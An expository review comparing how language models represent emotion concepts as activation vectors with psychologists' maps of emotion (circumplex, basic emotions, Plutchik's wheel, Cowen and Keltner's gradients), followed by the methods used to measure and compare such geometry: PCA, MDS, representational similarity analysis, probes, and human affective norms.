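# The geometry of emotion representations in language models, compared with human emotion taxonomies

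## How have psychologists mapped human emotions?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it computes afresh at each of its layers. A researcher can average the activations for many texts about fear, subtract the average over all the emotions in the study, and treat what remains as a direction that stands for fear. That direction is an emotion vector. The vectors for joy, nostalgia, disgust and so on sit at various distances and angles from one another, so together they make up a map. Psychologists were drawing maps of human emotion long before language models existed, and the question is how far the two kinds of map agree. (The question concerns emotion concepts. A model could have a perfectly human-looking map and feel nothing.)

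Psychologists have never settled on one map of human emotions, which is one reason it is hard to guess how a language model's emotion representations will compare with human taxonomies. The main candidates differ on how many axes there are, whether emotions come in separate groups, and whether fear and anger are close neighbors or exact opposites. Another reason is that several of the maps are based on people's judgments about emotion words. A language model learns from words, so it might reproduce such a map without capturing anything about how emotions feel or how bodies produce them.

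### Axes, and a ring around them

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out to measure meaning in general. In the 1950s, he had people rate many kinds of words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow, and then looked for a few dimensions that could reproduce the ratings. He repeatedly found the same three: evaluation, potency and activity. The corresponding dimensions for emotions are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), dominance (how much in control the person feels) and arousal (how activated or calm the emotion is).

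The evidence for potency is weaker than for Osgood's other two dimensions, evaluation and activity. Russell (1980) recounts in *A Circumplex Model of Affect* that James Averill's ratings of emotion terms supported evaluation and activity but produced two other dimensions, control and depth, in place of potency, while Russell's own work with Albert Mehrabian did find dominance. If Osgood's scheme holds for a language model, three axes should account for most of the variation among its emotion vectors. The same three should also appear for words like "kitten" and "war", since the scheme was never specific to emotions. Fear and anger are a useful test case because both are unpleasant and activated, which leaves only dominance to distinguish them. If no direction in a set of vectors tracked dominance, that would count against Osgood's third factor.

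When Russell wrote, most psychologists described affect as six to twelve independent factors, with sadness and elation as separate scales. If emotions are represented as vectors, independent ones are 90° apart. Russell thought that sadness and elation were opposites, 180° apart, and that all emotions fell in a ring around the two axes of valence and arousal, a layout called the circumplex. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), he recalled drawing the circle on a chalkboard as an undergraduate research assistant, from intuition alone, before he had the data.

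Russell's 1980 tests used 28 words. In one, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories and then arranged the categories around a circle, following instructions to put opposites across from each other and similar feelings close together. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. Because the task told students to use a circle, it is fairly weak evidence that emotions form one. In a better test, 34 other students, none of whom had ever enrolled in a psychology course, sorted the 28 words into 4 piles of similar states, then 7, then 10, then 13. Two words scored as more similar the more often they shared a pile, with extra weight for the finer sorts. Russell analyzed the scores with multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together in a space. The misfit dropped from .288 in one dimension to .073 in two, and then only to .053 in three, and the two-dimensional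 plot again looked like a ring. Finally, Russell plotted the words by people's direct ratings of pleasure and arousal, which were almost uncorrelated across the 28 words (.03). Each of the three layouts accounted for 94% or 95% of the variance in the others.

That agreement is impressive, but it depends somewhat on which words are included. The 28 words include "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy", which sit at the bottom of the ring. Leaving them out on the grounds that sleepiness is not an emotion would make the circle less complete.

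On the ring, an emotion at angle θ has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ. The cosine similarity of two emotions is the cosine of the angle between them, so the predicted similarity is 1 for synonyms, 0 for emotions a quarter turn apart and −1 for opposites. Russell's circular scaling put happy at 7.8°, excited at 48.6°, tense at 92.8°, miserable at 188.7°, sleepy at 271.9° and calm at 316.2°. Happy and miserable are therefore almost exactly opposite, at 181° apart, but tense and calm are only 137° apart, so antonyms are only approximately opposite even in the founding data. Fear and anger are close together in the unpleasant, high-arousal quadrant.

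Emotion words plotted in two dimensions must meet further conditions to form a ring. According to the Personality Project's *Testing Circumplex Structure*, the words must fill the spaces between the axes instead of clumping on them, be evenly spaced, and all lie at the same distance from the center, and no rotation of the axes can be better than any other. Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, ran simulations to find out which of ten statistical criteria can detect these properties. Four could distinguish words spread around a circle from words clumped on the axes, and one could distinguish equal axes from unequal ones.

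Evenly spaced points on a circle vary equally along any two perpendicular axes, so if a model's emotion vectors form such a circle, their first two principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) should be about the same size. If the first is several times larger than the second, the vectors form a thin ellipse instead. A second component that doesn't line up with arousal isn't by itself evidence against a circle, because all rotations of the axes are equally good. Russell pointed out that turning the axes by 45° gives excitement–depression and distress–contentment, which describe the same plane. He also conceded that a disk would be a better image than a circle, because mild feelings fall toward the middle.

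### Arousal as the strength of valence

On the ring, a feeling's valence (how pleasant it is) doesn't predict its arousal. Some theorists instead think arousal is the intensity of pleasure or displeasure. Plotting arousal against valence would then give a V, with neutral feelings at the bottom and ecstasy and horror at the two tips.

The V-shaped relation between valence and arousal shows up reliably when researchers average people's ratings of emotional pictures, but the evidence is less consistent for feelings themselves. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, compared six possible relations across eight data sets of 80 to 1,417 people. They found a weak V on average and large differences between individuals. Yik, Mues and colleagues (2023), in *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the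 globe*, asked 8,590 students in 33 societies to recall a clear moment from the day before and report how they had felt. Neither independence nor a symmetric V fitted the data. In the pooled data, arousal rose with pleasant feelings but not with unpleasant ones. Across samples, valence accounted for between 5% (Finland) and 43% (Beijing) of the variance in arousal, so there may be no single human relation between the two. Yik and colleagues note that some emotion lexicons do show the V, which matters here because researchers are likely to compare language models with lexicons.

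A ring and a V differ at neutral valence, where a ring includes both "astonished" at high arousal and "sleepy" at low arousal, whereas a V has only low arousal. If emotions form a V, none should be both very pleasant and very calm, or both very unpleasant and listless, which can be tested with serenity and gloom. A simple correlation between valence and arousal can't distinguish the two shapes because it is near zero for both a full ring and a symmetric V.

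### Separate kinds, wheels and trees

Paul Ekman, who studied facial expressions across cultures, held that there are a few distinct emotions with a biological basis, usually listed as happiness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust and sadness. According to Han and Adolphs (2024), in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos and everyday life*, the classical theory predicts a unique pattern of experience, bodily activation and neural activity for each emotion. These predictions don't concern the meanings of words, so to predict anything about a language model's vectors, one must also assume that people's concepts, and then their texts, follow the biological categories.

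Given that assumption, the vectors should form tight groups with few words between them. Terror, dread and panic would lie close to fear, and fury and irritation close to anger. The theory doesn't require the six kinds to be equally different from one another, but if they were, they would need five dimensions, and after centering each pair would have a cosine of −1/5, or an angle of about 102°. No emotion would then have an opposite. A continuous spread of words from fear to anger would count against the theory, but a valence axis would not, because points in a space with axes can still form clusters. Han and Adolphs also make this point, though in their data emotional experiences lay along continuous gradients instead of in clusters, even for the basic emotions.

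Robert Plutchik's wheel arranges eight primary emotions in a circle, as four opposite pairs: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, and surprise and anticipation. Each emotion varies in intensity, as from annoyance to anger to rage, and neighboring emotions blend, so joy and trust together make love. If emotions are represented as vectors, opposites should be 180° apart, and the vector for love should point somewhere between those for joy and trust. Annoyance, anger and rage should share a direction and differ in length. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it cannot test for this difference in intensity.

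Russell described Plutchik's circle as similar but not identical to his own circumplex. Russell places fear and anger next to each other, while Plutchik places them opposite each other, so the angle between these two emotions is strong evidence for choosing between the two arrangements.

Phillip Shaver and colleagues (1987) organized emotions into a tree by having students sort 135 emotion words by similarity and then applying hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest words first, then the closest groups, until all the words are in one group. The top split separated positive from negative emotions. Below it were the broad families of love, joy, anger, sadness, fear and, less securely, surprise, each containing more specific emotions. Developmental work has used the same layering. Storm, Storm and Ratchford (1988), in *Breadth of Meaning, Informativeness, and Superordination Relationships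 Among Selected Emotion Terms*, built their studies on sets of one basic word that children learn early and two more specific words from the same family.

Hierarchical clustering software returns a tree for any data, so the tree alone is not evidence that emotions are nested. If they are nested, the two largest distances among any three emotion words should be equal. For example, irritation and rage belong to one family and grief to another, so grief should be as far from irritation as it is from rage. Points on a ring generally break this rule. A tree built from a model's distances describes nesting in the model only if those distances roughly follow the rule. Otherwise, the branches are a product of the algorithm.

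### Many kinds, joined by gradients

The largest recent map comes from Cowen and Keltner (2017). *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* collected reports of what people felt while watching 2,185 short videos. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, 853 people took part. Some marked which of 34 emotion categories applied, and others rated the videos on 14 scales such as valence and dominance.

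Cowen and Keltner found at least 27 reliable dimensions, each a pattern of judgments that no combination of the others reproduces. People often misread these as 27 clusters, and *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (Cowen and Keltner, 2018) corrects the constructionist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues on this point. The number of dimensions doesn't determine how the clips are distributed along them, and Cowen and Keltner found smooth gradients between some emotions, for instance from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, and from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe. They also found that the category labels captured most of the information in the 14 scales, while the scales missed much of the information in the labels.

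Han and Adolphs used about a thousand of the same clips with their own 28 rating scales and kept three dimensions, compared with Cowen and Keltner's 27. Part of the difference surely comes from the scales, but much of it comes from the rule for counting dimensions. Han and Adolphs stopped at three factors because these explained 81% of the common variance in the ratings of the videos, and a fourth raised that only to 83%. Cowen and Keltner counted every pattern that people report reliably, however little variance it explains, so both numbers can be right. A 2024 follow-up, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, used the reliability approach again and found at least 21 dimensions that English-language and Japanese raters shared.

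Anyone who counts dimensions in a model faces the same choice. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so it is easy to find 27 in a large set of emotion vectors. The number is meaningful only if the same dimensions appear when the researcher extracts the vectors again from different texts. If Cowen and Keltner's map fits the model, fear should also lie between anxiety and horror, and reliable structure should remain after the researcher removes valence, arousal and dominance.

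### Appraisal and construction

Appraisal theorists hold that an emotion is determined by how a person evaluates the event that triggers it, including whether it is good for them, whether they expected it, who caused it and whether they can do anything about it. Guilt and anger may be equally unpleasant, but guilt involves blaming oneself and anger involves blaming someone else. The theory therefore predicts several axes beyond valence, each matching an appraisal such as control, certainty or responsibility. Fear and anger, for example, should differ in control and blame. Finding no axes beyond valence, or finding some that match no appraisal, would count against the theory.

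Theorists disagree about what counts as part of an emotion. Russell set aside dimensions beyond valence and arousal because they seemed to describe beliefs about an emotion's causes or consequences rather than the emotion itself. Appraisal theorists consider those beliefs central to emotion. Cowen and Keltner's finding that 14 appraisal scales cannot recover the emotion categories challenges the appraisal view, though a defender can reply that the study used the wrong scales.

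Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is the best-known constructionist account. On this view, people put emotions together from general ingredients, and learned concepts and language do the sorting. "Fear" covers instances that differ widely in feeling, bodily state and behavior: fear of a bear, fear of an exam, the enjoyable fear of a roller coaster. The theory therefore predicts no fixed number of axes. It does predict wide spread within a category, heavy overlap between categories, and a layout that changes with context and language. Tight groups that stay put across contexts and languages would count against it. An emotion vector is a poor instrument for checking this, since averaging over many fear texts throws away exactly the variation that Barrett's theory is about. (Basic-emotion and constructionist theorists can also read the same model evidence in opposite ways.)

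| Map | Main axes | Layout | Fear and anger | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osgood's factors | Three: evaluation, potency, activity | No particular shape | Apart on potency only | No axis that tracks dominance |
| Russell's ring | Two, about equal in size | Continuous circle, antonyms near 180° | Neighbors | Gaps, or one axis far larger than the other |
| V-shape | Valence, with arousal as its strength | Bent line | Close, on the unpleasant arm | Intense serenity or gloom; high arousal at neutral valence |
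| Basic emotions | Up to five for six kinds | Tight groups with gaps | Separate groups | A continuous smear |
| Plutchik's wheel | Two, plus intensity as length | Eight directions, with blends between neighbors | 180° apart | A small angle between them |
| Shaver's tree | Positive–negative split first | Families inside families | Separate negative branches | Distances that do not nest |
| Cowen and Keltner's gradients | About 27, many of them small | Smooth passages along certain routes | Distinct dimensions | Only noise after valence, arousal and dominance |
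| Appraisal theories | Several, such as control and blame | Position follows from appraisals | Apart on control and blame | Extra axes that match no appraisal |
| Constructed emotion | No fixed number | Broad overlap that shifts with context | Depends on context | The same tight groups everywhere |

### How much of this is about words?

Osgood's factors, Russell's first three studies and Shaver's tree are all based on judgments about words. Han and Adolphs caution that reading a single word probably does not make anyone feel much, so participants report what the word is supposed to mean.

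Russell acknowledged studying laymen's concepts of emotion, but argued that this was enough. In Russell's view, people interpret their own inner states before they experience them as emotions, using the same mental map that they use to understand faces and words. The evidence was a fourth study, in which 343 students rated how well each of 518 adjectives described their feelings that day. Two components accounted for 45.8% of the variance in the 28 key words (or near synonyms), the next three added only 13.1%, and the plot resembled the earlier rings. More recent support comes from Han and Adolphs, who found that the correlations among their rating scales were much the same whether people were responding to written stories, videos or their own daily lives, with agreement between .91 and .95. But people in all of these studies answered on scales with verbal labels, so none of the studies fully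 separated emotions from words.

Language models' emotion representations seem most likely to match the maps of Osgood, Russell or Shaver, because those maps describe how people use emotion words, which is what models learn. Clean groups matching Ekman's categories would be more surprising, since he based his case on faces.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Psychologists still have no agreed map of human emotions. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, stated that describing affect requires two dimensions. A quarter of a century later, Han and Adolphs wrote that studies had still reached no consensus on the structure of emotional experience. Researchers have since looked for that structure in brain activity too, but the evidence is mixed. *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional*, which used nearly all of Cowen and Keltner's videos,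 found that brain activity formed cluster-like groups that matched categories better than dimensions, though some of the groups overlapped.

Work at Emory University supports a map with axes. In March, Emory University (2026) reported a study in which the hippocampus represented emotion concepts in a hierarchy of pleasantness and bodily reaction, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tracked how those concepts relate to one another. In November, Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, tested what kind of map the prefrontal region holds.

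Their test borrows from research on navigation. When an animal moves through a space, each of its grid cells fires at many locations that form a triangular lattice. The firing pattern therefore varies with the animal's heading, repeating every 60°. Ma and Kragel looked for the same sixfold pattern in emotion. They scanned 18 people who watched one facial expression morph into another, or read two phrases in sequence, and treated each change as movement in a direction on the plane of valence and arousal.

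Activity patterns in the prefrontal region were slightly more alike for pairs of steps that both lined up with the estimated grid than for pairs offset by 30° (correlations of .0801 and .0729, p = .0014). There was no such effect for threefold, fourfold, fivefold, sevenfold or eightfold symmetry. A grid orientation that the researchers estimated from phrases also fit the responses to faces, and vice versa, which suggests that the code represents emotion rather than visual features of the stimuli. When they constructed the plane from category ratings instead of valence and arousal ratings, they found only the transfer from phrases to faces. They found no grid signal in the entorhinal cortex, the region best known for grid cells, though the scanner signal was weaker there. However, the preprint *Neurons in the human entorhinal cortex map abstract emotion space* reports grid-like firing across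 a two-dimensional emotion space in direct recordings from neurosurgical patients.

This is the best evidence so far that the valence–arousal plane is more than a convenient way to plot questionnaire responses. But the study and its effect were both small, and the design favored the two axes because participants had to judge on every trial whether valence or arousal had changed. A test for a two-dimensional grid also cannot rule out further dimensions. Ma and Kragel used a language model, ChatGPT-4o, to generate the candidate phrases for each emotion, which ten pilot participants then helped to screen.

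## How is a model's emotion geometry measured?

A researcher needs a position for each emotion inside a language model before comparing the model with any of these human maps. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Every layer revises each token's list using information from the tokens before it. Google's Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers and uses lists of 4,608 numbers, so a story of 200 tokens produces 9,200 lists. The researcher has to choose which texts, tokens and layer to use, and then reduce the chosen lists to one vector per emotion.

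### From stories to emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the reference point for much recent work. Anthropic did not release the study's code or texts, but Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the procedure for Gemma 2 27B and documented each step, including choices the original did not specify.

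Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, among them "afraid", "joyful", "nostalgic" and "infatuated", and 100 topics. Claude wrote 12 short stories for every combination of topic and emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Every emotion got the same topics because if most of the grief stories took place in hospitals, for example, the grief vector would partly represent hospitals. The stories also had to convey the emotion without naming it, so that the vector would not simply represent the word. The vector could still reflect words that tend to accompany an emotion, such as "trembling" for fear. Hollowell had Claude write new stories from the same prompt, then read 300 of them. All but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none named it.

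The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward. This cutoff removes the scene-setting at the start, since a story has normally established its emotion by the 50th token. Averaging also limits the influence of any single word.

The next average is over all 1,200 stories for an emotion. If h̄(e) is that average for emotion e, the emotion vector is

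v(e) = h̄(e) − (1/171) Σ h̄(j),

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction by the same author. It also makes every vector relative to the list. The fear vector describes how fear stories differ from the average story in this particular set, so a list with twenty more words for kinds of fear would produce a somewhat different fear vector.

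Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could still influence activation along these vectors. To reduce this, they collected activations for emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of those activations. They kept the largest components until they had enough to explain half the variance, and removed those directions, u(1), u(2) and so on, from each emotion vector:

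v′(e) = v(e) − Σ [v(e) · u(k)] u(k).

The reasoning is that a direction separating neutral dialogues about cooking from neutral dialogues about tax probably has little to do with emotion. But the same direction may also carry emotional information, which this step would delete, and the 50% threshold is a judgment call. The cleanup doesn't seem to matter much, though. In Hollowell's replication, it removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors, and the correlation between the first principal component and human pleasantness ratings rose from .68 to .72.

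Researchers measure the geometry separately at each layer. Sofroniew and colleagues reported most of their results for a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude, so Hollowell used layer 31 of Gemma's 46.

### A map of four emotions

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and the procedure produced joy (2, 1), calm (2, −1), fear (−2, 1) and sadness (−2, −1). The formula for cosine similarity is

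cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For joy and calm this gives (4 − 1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6. The last column of the table shows distances on a second map, where the same four emotions are at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so that valence and arousal count equally.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Distance | Distance on the square map |
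|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and calm | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fear and sadness | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Joy and fear | −0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm and sadness | −0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Joy and sadness | −1 | 4.47 | 2.83 |
| Calm and fear | −1 | 4.47 | 2.83 |

Cosine similarity is very sensitive to whether the researcher has subtracted the mean. Suppose joy is (2, 1) and sadness is (−2, −1), which gives a cosine similarity of −1. If all the stories shared a large common component that added 10 to every number, joy would become (12, 11) and sadness (8, 9). Their cosine similarity would then be 0.99, although their relative positions would be the same. Two studies that subtract different baselines can therefore report very different cosines for the same model.

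Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes of the map. For n vectors with a mean of zero, it computes the matrix

C = (1/n) Σ v(e) v(e)ᵀ

and finds its eigenvectors, which are the axes, and its eigenvalues λ, which are the variances along them. Axis k accounts for a share λ(k) / Σ λ of the total. In the toy example the variances are 4 and 1. The first axis has joy and calm at one end and fear and sadness at the other, so it is valence, with 80% of the variance. The second separates joy and fear from calm and sadness, so it is arousal, with 20%.

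The axes PCA produces are unnamed, and which end counts as positive is arbitrary. Researchers name an axis by looking at the emotions at its two ends, or by correlating positions along it with affective norms (published human ratings). Sofroniew and colleagues used correlations for the 45 of their emotions that had ratings, and matched the first two axes to valence and arousal.

Sometimes a researcher has only distances and no vectors, as Russell did with his sorted words, and has to recover the points by multidimensional scaling (MDS). Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the classical version. It squares every distance in the table D and computes

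B = −½ J D² J, with J = I − (1/n) 11ᵀ.

D² means squaring each entry of D, I is the identity matrix, and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Multiplying by J on both sides subtracts the row and column averages, which centers the map at zero. The coordinates are the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the toy distances, the eigenvalues are 16 and 4, so the split is again 80% to 20%. The splits match because classical MDS and PCA give the same map when the distances are straight-line distances.

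The orientation of an MDS map is arbitrary, so researchers have to rotate the map before comparing it with human ratings. Choi and Weber used Procrustes alignment, which rotates and rescales each map to fit human valence and arousal ratings as closely as possible. They then calculated R², the share of the variance in the human ratings that the fitted map reproduces.

### Comparing a model with people

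A different approach avoids aligning the maps at all. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers want to compare brains with computer models. There is no obvious way to match a brain cell with a unit in a model, but as *Representational geometry* points out, correlating the two tables of distances makes such matching unnecessary. With n emotions, each table has n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, and the RSA score is

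r = corr(d_model, d_human),

where each d is the list of distances for all the pairs. For 171 emotions that means 14,535 pairs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlation, which asks only whether the same pairs are close and the same pairs are far apart. An ordinary correlation assumes that the two sets of distances have a straight-line relationship, and there is often no reason to expect that.

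An RSA score can be misleadingly low or high. The two sets of distances in the table above correlate at only .65 (.87 by rank), although both maps have the same axes, put every emotion in the same quadrant, and differ only in how much weight they give valence. If arousal is removed from the toy model's map, so that joy and calm both sit at (2, 0) and fear and sadness both sit at (−2, 0), the new distances still correlate at .98 with the original ones. When valence accounts for most of the variance, a high score may reflect little else, so it is worth checking how much similarity remains after removing valence.

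How high would the score be by luck? The label-shuffling test keeps both maps fixed, randomly reassigns the emotion names on one of them, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that equal or beat the real score) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The emotions have to be shuffled, rather than the individual distances. Each of the 171 emotions appears in 170 pairs, so the 14,535 distances are far from independent, and an ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the evidence.

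The test cannot produce a small p-value with too few emotions. Four emotion names have 24 possible orders. Swapping joy with calm, or fear with sadness, leaves a perfect match on valence intact, so 4 of the 24 orders, including the true one, match perfectly and p cannot fall below .17. Hollowell used 45 emotions and 5,000 shuffles to test the two main axes against human ratings. No shuffle matched the real correlation on either axis, which gives p ≈ .0002. Choi and Weber used 2,000 shuffles to test their R². A tiny p-value means that the agreement is very unlikely to be luck, even if it isn't close. The flattened map, for example, would pass easily with enough emotions.

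### Other ways to get a map

Subtracting averages is the simplest way to find a direction for an emotion. Another is to train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes an activation h and predicts the emotion. The usual choice is logistic regression, which for a yes-or-no question computes

P(fear) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

The weights w form a direction that may differ from the direction of the difference between averages. Training selects whatever best separates the labeled examples, including accidental features of the texts. A probe therefore measures whether the information is available to a classifier, and it needs testing on different material. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state. According to Hollowell, the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the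 researchers concluded that it had probably overfitted.

Choi and Weber trained a separate classifier for each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. Their texts came from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human raters had labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked each model to name the emotion in a comment and kept the activations for comments it labeled correctly. For each pair, they trained the classifier on 80% of these activations and tested it on the remaining 20%. If it can hardly distinguish annoyance from anger, for example, the two are close together.

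Accuracy can't exceed 1, so when a classifier is nearly perfect for two pairs of emotions, its accuracy can't show that one pair is much farther apart than the other. In Gemma-2-9B, the average accuracy was above .9 at every layer. If accuracy were perfect for every pair, all the emotions would appear equally far apart, and 20 such emotions would need 19 equally important dimensions. Choi and Weber estimated about 17 effective dimensions for their 20 emotions in this model. They attribute the high number to noise and variation unrelated to the task, but I expect the limit on accuracy contributes too.

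They also repeated the analysis with ordinary cosine distance, 1 − cos(h̄(i), h̄(j)), which has no such ceiling, and report that their main findings held. The map is also limited to the comments that Gemma-2-9B labeled correctly, which were only about 19% of the total.

Researchers can also give the model one word at a time instead of stories or comments. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* with 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal, recording the activation at each word's last token. This makes large comparisons with human lexicons easy, but the words have no context, so the same activation has to represent "mad" meaning angry and "mad" meaning insane.

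Two other methods use only the model's answers. Sun and colleagues asked each model to rate 27 emotion labels from −1 to +1 for valence and for arousal, and averaged the answers over three wordings of the question. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compares models' estimates of the emotions that videos evoke with viewers' reports. Ratings like these measure what a model can state about emotions, which may differ from how its activations are arranged, and they cannot reveal an axis that the researchers didn't ask about.

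Similarity judgments leave the axes open. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, presented models with three emotional videos at a time, or captions of them, and asked which was the odd one out. Choosing one video implies that the other two are the most similar pair. An algorithm then gives each video a list of non-negative numbers, x, and adjusts the lists until they predict the choices. The probability that videos i and j stay together when k is the third is

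P(i, j) = e^(x(i) · x(j)) / [e^(x(i) · x(j)) + e^(x(i) · x(k)) + e^(x(j) · x(k))].

Du and colleagues used 2,180 videos, which can form about 1.7 billion triplets. They collected 7.1 million judgments from a model that processed the videos and 5.5 million from one that processed the captions. Thirty numbers per video were enough, because adding more did not improve the predictions. For the human side of the comparison, they simulated choices from existing ratings of the videos instead of asking people to judge triplets, so a difference between the model and human maps could come partly from the rating scales.

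### Decodable or dominant?

If arousal in the toy example shrinks from ±1 to ±0.1, it accounts for only 0.25% of the variance, and a plot of the map would look like a line. A classifier that uses the second number can still separate joy from calm perfectly, as long as there is no noise. Arousal is still decodable because supervised training can recover it, but it is no longer dominant, since PCA would give it almost no weight.

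Nili and colleagues draw a similar contrast between decoding, which detects whether information is present, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which describes the geometry. Which method is appropriate depends on the theory of emotion being tested. Russell's ring requires valence and arousal to be about equally dominant, whereas a theory in which people distinguish calm from activated emotions requires only that arousal be decodable.

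Results from Sun and colleagues show how far apart the two can be. In Llama 3.1-8B, the best single principal component correlated with arousal at only .54. They then used ridge regression, which looks for a weighted combination of components that fits the ratings:

β = argmin ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖².

Z holds the emotions' positions on the components, y holds the ratings, and the second term penalizes large weights. With this fit, the correlation rose to .87. Some of that rise would occur with any ratings, because there were only 27 emotions, and without the penalty 26 components could fit any 27 ratings perfectly. In a more demanding test, on the 44,728 single words, which were not used in the fitting, the arousal axis correlated with human ratings at no more than .23, though isolated words may also be a poor guide to arousal.

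Which axis explains the most variance also depends on which emotions are in the set. If we keep only fear and sadness from the original toy example, arousal accounts for all the variance, even though the model is unchanged, because the two emotions have the same valence. So "the main axis of a model's emotion space" always means the main axis for a particular set of emotions and texts.

### Are emotions really directions?

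An emotion vector is useful only if the model represents emotion concepts as directions in its activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts in general this way. Under this hypothesis, adding two vectors should combine their concepts, and making a vector longer should intensify its concept.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives counterexamples to the assumptions that a longer vector represents more of the same thing and that a sum of vectors represents a blend. They involve steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text in order to change the output. Hewitt trained a single vector that, depending on its length, steered a model toward four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward their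 own task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated third one.

Hewitt built these vectors to misbehave, whereas an emotion vector is an average over many natural examples. Hewitt rejects this difference as a defense of emotion vectors, arguing that averages of activations in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better than differences between averages. The claim that averages are more natural needs a precise definition of "natural". Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but objects to relying on all of them to do so.

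The objection seems right about steering, but it matters less for the geometry. The distance between the average activations for fear and joy can be compared with human judgments whatever the model does with those activations. The risk lies in assuming that the geometry also captures Plutchik's intensities and blends. Finding a vector for anger doesn't show that doubling it gives rage, or that adding the vectors for joy and trust gives love. A researcher would have to extract vectors for rage and love separately and check where they fall.

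PCA and classical MDS also treat the space as flat. Choi and Weber checked this with Isomap, which replaces straight-line distances with the shortest routes through neighboring emotions. The Isomap maps were noticeably better at keeping neighboring emotions together only in one dimension. With two or more dimensions, the difference on a measure of this was generally below .03. This result supports only the use of flat maps, though Hollowell also cites it as support for treating emotions as directions. Hewitt's experiments concern how a model responds when someone lengthens or adds vectors, and a model can respond very unevenly to movements through a space that is almost perfectly flat.

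## How well can human emotion ratings be predicted from word vectors and model states?

Valence ratings are easy to predict from text. Since 2012, methods ranging from averaging the ratings of a word's neighbors to asking GPT-4o have produced valence scores that correlate with human ratings at about .7 to .9. All of these methods do worse on arousal. It is hard to judge how well they predict dominance, partly because human ratings of it barely agree across the standard lists.

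### What the human ratings measure

The targets for these predictions are published human ratings called affective norms. The classic list, Bradley and Lang's Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW, 1999), covers 1,034 words. Its raters used the Self-Assessment Manikin, which *Measuring emotion* (1994) describes as a non-verbal picture scale for pleasure, arousal and dominance. Russell and Mehrabian's older list (1977) covers only 151 terms, but all of them describe emotional states.

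Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, extended ANEW more than tenfold. They recruited 1,827 people through Mechanical Turk. For each list of about 350 words, people rated how they felt while reading each word on a single dimension, from 1 to 9. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings per dimension. The valence scale ran from happy at 1 to unhappy at 9. This seems to have confused some people, whose answers implied that "jail" made them very happy. The researchers reversed a person's ratings when they ran opposite to the average, which happened in about 9% of cases.

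*Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) used comparisons instead of a rating scale. Raters saw four words at a time and chose the highest and lowest on one of these dimensions, which gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. A word's score is the proportion of times it was chosen as highest minus the proportion of times it was chosen as lowest. Each of the 20,007 words appeared in eight sets of four, and at least six people judged each set.

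*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) expands this lexicon to 55,001 words and phrases. It keeps the 2018 entries and adds new ones, each rated by about eight people on a scale from −3 to 3. These raters were asked to choose the answers that most English speakers would agree with, so their ratings reflect convention more than their own feelings.

| List | Entries | Reliability: valence | Arousal | Dominance |
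|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues, 2013 | 13,915 | .91 | .69 | .77 |
| Mohammad, 2018 | 20,007 | .95 | .90 | .90 |
| Mohammad, 2025 | 55,001 | .99 | .98 | .96 |

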